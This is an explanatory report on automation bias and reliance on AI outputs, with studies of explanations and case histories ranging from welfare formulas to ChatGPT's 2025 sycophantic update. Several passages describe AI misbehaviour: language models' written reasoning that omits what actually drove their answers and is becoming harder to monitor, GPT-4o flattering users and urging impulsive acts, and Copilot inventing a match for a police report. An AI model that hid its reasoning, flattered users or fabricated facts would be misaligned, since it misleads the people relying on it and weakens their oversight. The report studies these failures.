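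Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a check takes five minutes and catches half the errors, and each uncaught error gives the clerk 100 minutes of extra work. Checking then takes her five minutes per output but saves her only one on average. If an error could kill a tenant, checking is clearly worthwhile for him, but the risk to him does not change how much time the clerk saves. Reliance also grows as tools improve, because a lower error rate reduces the average time saved by each check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People also defer more as outputs become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

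The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people depended on it more when they were short of time and another in which they depended on it less. One possible reason for the second result is that reading and weighing advice takes time, so a hurried person may ignore it.

Fluency may lead people to act on outputs they cannot check, but there is little direct evidence for this. A language model sounds confident even when it is wrong, whereas a nervous colleague might hesitate. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a reasonable concern that this increases automation bias, but none of the studies it found had tested the effect directly.

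Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect the size of automation bias. But holding people accountable for accuracy is fair only if they can check the outputs.

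### Why people don't learn from the tool's mistakes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether users notice over time that a tool is wrong. The participants were practising physicians recruited online, with 105 in the first experiment after exclusions. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or slightly sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

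The physicians generally trusted the labels and did not learn from the outcomes. In a second experiment the drug had no effect on any patient, and the physicians did not realise that either. This may be partly because acting on a label produces evidence that seems to support it. If a physician treats 24 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 15 of the 30 others, about 18 patients in the first group will recover and between 13 and 14 in the second. The labels will seem accurate, but the first group did better only because more of its patients received the drug. To see the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients in each group, which is easier with a written record than from memory.

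People do respond to errors they can see. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively.

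More errors reduced reliance only slightly. If the ten attempts predicted later success exactly, a participant who did not mind risk should have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The comparison is rough because participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams, but it suggests that people undervalued the better tool and underestimated how much worse the unreliable one was.

Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the bids differed by one or two cents, which was not statistically significant. People may give too little weight to simple mistakes, which can reveal that tasks easy for a person are not always easy for the system.

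### Do explanations cure over-reliance?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI than alone, but explanations did not add to the benefit, although many developers had hoped that explanations would make models safer to use by helping people spot bad reasoning.

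Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some then saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and these predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray areas that had influenced the prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors.

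Some of the evidence against explanations is weaker. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) concluded that explanations worsened automation bias among people monitoring drones. Online participants understood 62.5% of the situation correctly when the drone had decided correctly, and 23% when it had not. This comparison shows that people believed wrong explanations, but not how they would have done without any explanation.

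Citations are now a common form of explanation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

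The harm appeared when the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought no passage supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without supporting the answer, and the physicians did not reliably see the difference. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so the cases with seemingly supportive passages may have been harder in other ways. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that showing a source leads people to verify the answer.

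*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations did reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. They did little when the maze was easy enough to check without help. This agrees with the calculation above, since an explanation that shortens a check from five minutes to ten seconds makes the check worth doing.

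Many explanations of AI outputs fail because they don't help people check the answer. Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it reaches the exit or hits a wall. A heat map on an X-ray shows a clinician which areas influenced the model's output, but she still has to decide for herself whether the patient has pneumonia. A citation makes checking easy if the passage states the answer outright, but it can mislead if the reader has to infer the answer.

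*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a correct answer. When players and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose the answer worked barely better than chance.

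### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three versions in an experiment where 199 participants with access to AI advice chose healthier ingredients for meals. One version required participants to decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

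People can still be swayed by wrong advice after making their own decision first. Chanda and colleagues required every physician to answer before seeing the model's advice, and those who started out right still switched to the wrong answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the advice was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so it cannot show whether answering first helped. Recording the first answer also lets an organisation count how often the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one. Without that record, the organisation cannot tell whether someone who followed wrong advice was persuaded by it or would have made the same mistake anyway.

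A warning attached to individual outputs may be more practical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians, all with AI training, judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

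The trial tested the two cues together, so it isn't clear which one worked. The traffic light may also fail when users most need help, because different language models can make the same mistake. Another way to direct users' attention is to tell them which kinds of case a model tends to get wrong. Cabrera and colleagues found such descriptions useful in an experiment.

### Can a model's written reasoning serve as a record?

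Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps make the model much less of a black box only if they are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what actually drove the answer, which readers may be tempted to assume.

Experiments show that a language model's explanation of its answer often leaves out what influenced that answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes steering models towards particular answers, either with worked examples in which the correct option was always "A" or with an answer suggested by the user. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across a set of reasoning tasks, with the largest drop coming from the user's suggestions. The models' written reasoning justified the answers on other grounds and almost never mentioned these influences. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What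 They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Those models are now old, but the problem may persist in newer ones. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor. If the written steps become less informative as models improve, an organisation that relies on those steps for oversight may lose information even if its procedures stay the same.

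Users find written reasoning persuasive. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians compared the reasoning of different models and then ranked their final answers. When they preferred the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which used tools in ways they could verify, they ranked its answer first in 57.7% of cases. When they rejected its reasoning as circular or invented, they ranked its answer second or third in 98% of cases. Bad reasoning can therefore be a useful warning sign, but good reasoning is weaker evidence because a model can argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

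Written reasoning is still worth keeping in a runtime log. It shows what the model produced, and sometimes contains an obvious mistake, such as a misread date. But an investigator who wants to know what caused an answer also needs the inputs, settings and model version, so that she can change one and see whether the answer changes.

### Interpretable models or tested ones?

If explanations of black boxes are unreliable, one solution is to avoid using them for important decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A person can follow an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points score, directly. Rudin argued that an explanation added to a black box must be wrong in some cases, because people could use a perfectly matching explanation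 in place of the model.

Rudin also argued that interpretability does not usually reduce accuracy, at least when the data come as a table of meaningful facts. Her main example was COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending using a secret formula. A model with a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. If someone enters the wrong number of offences, a defendant can spot the mistake in the simple model and ask for a correction, but it may go unnoticed in a secret score.

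The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that where causal knowledge is incomplete, demonstrated accuracy matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because studies showed that they worked. Plausible explanations, however, have often misled doctors. London concluded that requiring models to be interpretable could deprive patients of more accurate ones.

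Both arguments are strongest in the cases they were written for. A bank or a court that works from a table of facts should first try an interpretable model, since it may lose nothing by doing so. For images and free text, there may be no simple model of comparable accuracy, and a hospital that rejected every opaque tool would miss some diseases it could have found. But London's argument depends on the tests matching how people use the tool. Unlike aspirin, a model can change after its trials, because the supplier can replace it overnight. A hospital that justifies an opaque tool by its accuracy therefore needs current test results for the version it uses, on patients like its own.

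Interpretability does not guarantee that users will catch errors either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Simple models may mainly help auditors and engineers, who have time to study them, rather than frontline staff.

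### When people rely too little

Ignoring good advice also causes harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Under-reliance is at least as common as over-reliance in several experiments. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 American physicians, published in 2024. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access therefore gained very little from a tool that outperformed them, though some may have asked it poor questions rather than dismissed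 its answers.

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were wrong at first rejected correct AI advice in 61 of 171 decisions (about 36%), and physicians who were right at first gave way to wrong advice in 17 of 48 (about 35%). Under-reliance caused more than three times as many errors as over-reliance because the model was usually right. In the trivia tournaments of Gor and colleagues, players missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, while wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7%. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of a team's two AI systems agreed with the players' own wrong answer.

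Other results are less clear than they look. Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure appears to include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice (about 524, based on the study's design). *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* reports rates of 27.4% for over-reliance and 52.9% for distrust of correct outputs with a model that reasoned without tools. These percentages are calculated from different totals, and there were more cases of over-reliance (67) than of distrust (37).

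*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. When people do worse because they overrule a better AI, at least part of the problem is that they rely on it too little.

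Experiments may also exaggerate over-reliance because of who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the studies reporting automation bias had used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Three others had experts do something close to their real work and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no automation bias had also used experts in this way. However, the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings and the physicians misled by ChatGPT were experts too. Expertise reduces over-reliance most when it enables people to check the particular output, and general familiarity with medicine or AI may not be enough.

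## What happened when welfare offices and hospitals relied on opaque models?

Three cases show how a small fault becomes a serious failure. Arkansas used a formula to ration home care, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and hundreds of American hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These tools came into use between 2013 and 2018 and were far simpler than today's language models. Courts, inquiries and researchers later obtained details that organisations usually keep to themselves, so each fault can be traced from start to finish. A fourth case, from 2025, involves an AI assistant.

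### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas's ARChoices programme pays for people with severe disabilities to have help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses decided how many hours each person needed until January 2016, when the state switched to a formula. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. Someone still visited each person and asked questions, but the formula used the answers to place the person in a tier with a fixed number of hours. A nurse who thought the number was too low could not change it.

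The programme served around 8,000 people, according to *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2017), a statement by the lawyers who challenged the formula. Their seven clients said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Justia), a summary of a 2017 ruling by the state's supreme court. Another summary of that ruling (Midpage, 2017) says that people went without food, remained in soiled clothing and missed treatments as a result.

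People noticed the cuts to their care at once, but nobody could explain them. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose help fell from 56 hours a week to 32. The assessor who visited her could not tell her why. Academic researchers had designed the formula and a software company had installed it, and assessors entered the answers and read off the result. About 60 of the answers counted, and a small difference in a few of them could move a person to a lower tier. A trained person could have worked through the rules by hand, so the formula was opaque because of secrecy and lack of training rather than complexity.

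The software also contained mistakes. Lecher reports that the company had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. These errors emerged only through litigation. Two recipients, Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, went to federal court over their cuts in 2016, according to an order published by Leagle, and Ledgerwood and six others sued in a state court in January 2017. Their lawyers could demand documents and question the people behind the formula under oath, which someone phoning the department to complain could not do.

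On 14 May 2018, about 28 months after the formula came into use, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using it. He based the ruling on the department's failure to give the public adequate notice, not on the formula's errors, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The department obtained approval for an emergency rule the same week. Its spokeswoman argued that the normal procedure would have taken months and left thousands of people waiting for services, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018). Kevin De Liban, the recipients' lawyer, replied that the department had invented the emergency to avoid public participation. A court held the department in contempt, but the supreme court overturned that order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices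 overturn contempt-of-court order*.

A new rule took effect on 1 October 2018. The judge found that the department had adopted it properly and lifted his ban. The Arkansas Supreme Court then dismissed the department's appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) because there was nothing left to decide. The litigation established that the state must announce such a formula properly before using it, but set no standard for accuracy, so a state could follow the procedure and still adopt a bad formula.

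### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their own estimates of their income and childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits office later checks whether they were entitled to it. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the risk model that the office introduced in 2013 to decide which claims to check. The model learned from past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each claim a risk score, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores.

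The official was not told why the model had given a family a high score. She could search the file for a missing receipt or a wrong figure, but she could not judge whether the score was justified. The family could not rebut it either, because nobody had explained it to them. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It judged this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

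A high score led to a check, and under the benefit rules a small discrepancy found there could result in a large debt. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove she paid €900 of her €1,000 share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes €10,000. If the office reduced the benefit in proportion to the unproven costs, she would owe about €91.

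The office also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence and refused them the usual repayment plans. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

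By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. That figure includes everyone whom the office treated unjustly, whether or not the model had selected them. In some cases the office used no model. A fraud team investigated childminding agencies, and the office stopped the benefits of families who used them. The National Ombudsman criticised one such investigation, which affected more than 200 families, in a 2017 report.

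The model caused people to be suspected partly because of their nationality. The all-or-nothing rule determined how much a family owed and would have been just as harsh on parents chosen at random. With a proportionate rule, a biased model would still have been unlawful, but it would mostly have caused unfair checks rather than ruinous debts.

The tax authority's managers also received a warning in March 2017, when Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote a memo advising that the office had acted unlawfully towards the families in the childminding case and should compensate them. The managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

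The state has since offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, added a hardship clause to the law and opened a public register of government algorithms. Compensation was still unfinished in 2025. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that a similar scandal could happen again.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems sells the software many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculated a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction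 model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Epic's documentation for its sepsis prediction model reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

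At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they ignored all repeat alerts. Clinicians already suspected sepsis in many of the cases it flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

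The gap between the two AUCs came mainly from what Epic had trained the model to predict. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore perform well by detecting signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. His team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened, since staff learn nothing new from an alert at that point.

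A later Michigan study found that the older model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. This fell to 62% with data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) described the model as no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before treatment or tests.

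Epic disputed the 2021 findings, telling Fierce Healthcare that hospitals should tune the model before using it and that a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms. Both points are true, but a higher threshold can only increase the share of cases missed, which was already two in three. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic also objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and overlooked two published studies of the model. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides were measuring different things. But a hospital buying an early warning system needs to know whether its warnings come early.

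How much hospitals knew is also disputed. According to ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, the researchers said the developer had chosen what went into its confidential information sheet, and argued that nobody could tell how far to trust it without an independent test. Epic replied that customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. If so, customers had a good deal of documentation. But outside researchers could not readily examine it, and its headline figure did not show how the model performed before clinicians had acted.

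The model's performance also varied between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, so a good result at one hospital gave little assurance that the model would work well at another.

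Nobody has established how many patients the model harmed. The 1,709 patients it missed may still have been treated, because doctors and nurses were also looking for sepsis. The model would have harmed patients if staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance, or stopped paying attention to alerts after too many false alarms. The Michigan study did not measure either effect.

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, it used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis that Epic said did not exist when it developed the first version. Hospitals could also train the new version on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new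 version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

The second version is harder to understand than the first because it combines many decision trees instead of using a weighted sum of inputs, but it is more accurate at every site. Replacing the black box with a simpler model would not have solved the original problem, which was the definition of sepsis and the choice of inputs.

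The new version still needs local testing. One health system had to set its threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The researchers could count only patients who eventually received antibiotics and a culture test, so their results exclude cases that clinicians never recognised.

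By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### A match that never took place

Organisations now have similar problems with general-purpose AI assistants that anyone can open in a browser. In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended barring supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, agreed on 16 October. After public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written report so that the group could reconsider the question on 24 October.

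That report stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, listed this among eight inaccuracies in the force's report in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. An interviewee had told his inspectors that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Anyone could have checked the fixture in a minute or two, so this was a clear case of over-reliance. The force had a dedicated intelligence team, but some of the report's contents had not gone through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

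The force then took months to identify the source of the error. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says that Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that the error came from "social media scraping" and not from AI. On 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this on 12 January, 80 days after the panel had considered the report, and attributed the error to Copilot. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and his officers had not initially told him about it. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised him for failing to find out what had happened after MPs first asked.

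AI was only part of the reason for the ban. The panel had made its decision before the invented match appeared in any document. The committee did find that some questionable claims in an earlier police letter, dated 10 October, also came from an AI search. But the force had other information, including intelligence about threats to the visiting supporters, and an officer had discussed Maccabi's earlier match in Amsterdam with Dutch police. The officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email, so inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. Both Cooke and the committee concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to exaggerate the risk from Maccabi's supporters. This bias also made officers more inclined to believe the false details in Copilot's output.

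Guildford has since left the force. The police complaints body is investigating him for gross misconduct, and three other officers are under investigation, according to Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation*. The committee asked the government to consider whether safety advisory groups need guidance on challenging the evidence they receive.

### Would better records have prevented the harm?

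In Arkansas, better records could have prevented the coding errors. Before switching to the formula, the department could have tested it on a few hundred people whose hours nurses had already set, then compared the results with the nurses' decisions. Unusually large cuts for people with cerebral palsy would have prompted someone to inspect the code. A written list of the conditions the formula was supposed to account for would also have exposed the missing diabetes problems.

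Even correct software would have cut many people's hours. The cuts affected many of the programme's 8,800 recipients, while the cerebral palsy error affected hundreds. Proper notice and a plain explanation would have made it easier for everyone else whose hours were cut to challenge the formula, perhaps before it took effect. Whether the state would then have chosen a more generous formula is a political question.

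In the Netherlands, records would probably have shortened the harm but not prevented it. If the official had seen that nationality contributed to a family's score, she or a colleague might have objected years before the regulator did. A log of which families the model had selected would also have helped the state find them and work out how much of the damage the model caused. But neither record would have changed the all-or-nothing rule, and managers who disregarded Palmen's memo might have disregarded these records too.

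Documentation had the best chance of preventing the problem in the Epic case. A sentence explaining that the reported AUC included predictions made after doctors had started to act would have warned any hospital that wanted early alerts. Hospitals could also have run the model for a few months without alerting staff and compared its scores with patients' outcomes. Many lacked the data scientists to do this, and Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally. The continued use of the first version shows that buyers don't necessarily act on published test results.

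The police force could have prevented its error most easily by requiring a source for every factual claim in the report. An officer looking for a source for the West Ham match would have found that it never happened. A runtime log of the Copilot search would have helped only after the error, when the chief constable needed a correct answer before speaking to MPs.

The table compares the three historical cases.

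| | Arkansas | Netherlands | Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fault | Software omitted diabetes problems and miscoded cerebral palsy | Model treated nationality as a sign of risk | Model learned to recognise sepsis that clinicians already suspected |
| Who relied on the output | Assessors and the state department | Officials who reviewed claims | Doctors and nurses |
| Record missing or withheld | Proper public notice and a usable explanation of the formula | Reasons for a family's risk score | Accuracy before clinicians had acted |
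| Time to discovery | Cuts: immediate. Errors: only through litigation | About seven years | About three years |
| Scale | Wrong results for hundreds; cuts for many of 8,800 recipients | More than 40,000 parents, including those the model did not select | 67% of sepsis cases missed at one health system; harm to patients unknown |
| What ended it | A court order over public notice | A court reversal, press and parliamentary pressure | A new version in 2022, though many organisations kept the old one |
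| What better records could have done | Prevented the coding errors, but not all the cuts | Shortened the harm | Prevented poor use of the model, if hospitals had acted on them |

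## What happened when AI companies missed faults in their own models?

AI companies usually have far better records of their models than welfare offices or hospitals have of theirs. They hold the training data, test results, logs and earlier versions, and they employ the people who made each change. They have still overlooked faults in their own models, in one case for about three months. Sometimes the company had never measured what went wrong. At other times it had the evidence, but nobody read it, or the people who read it let the work continue. Most public knowledge of these cases comes from the companies' own later accounts.

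### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

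OpenAI trained the update partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This score can reward agreement because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The new score and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

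Before releasing the combined update, the company ran its standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy can harm people who use the chatbot innocently. Some staff who tried the model by hand worried about a change in tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

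OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But it did not test updates for sycophancy before releasing them. Testing both the old and new versions would have provided a baseline, and might have given OpenAI a measure of what vaguely bothered its testers, to weigh against the good results. The A/B test was a poor substitute because such tests count the same thumbs-up clicks that had helped cause the fault. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the A/B test.

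OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision looks worse in hindsight than it did then. Experienced testers may often say a new version seems slightly odd, and OpenAI gave no figures in either account for how often such comments precede a real problem.

Users learned little from the documentation. OpenAI did not announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' concerns or the missing test. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called that explanation "relatively thin". He welcomed the fuller explanation of 2 May and compared it to a good post-mortem, the account that engineers write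 after a service fails.

OpenAI acted quickly after it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It monitored the results for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. In the delay formula, detection took three days and containment about two. OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing the cause, which it was still investigating on 2 May, because it had kept an earlier version that worked. Neither account estimates how many people acted on bad advice in the meantime.

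### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was giving worse answers. The company eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Models | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for a different purpose | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September, complete by mid-September on most platforms |
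| Corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | The system sometimes dropped the most likely next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

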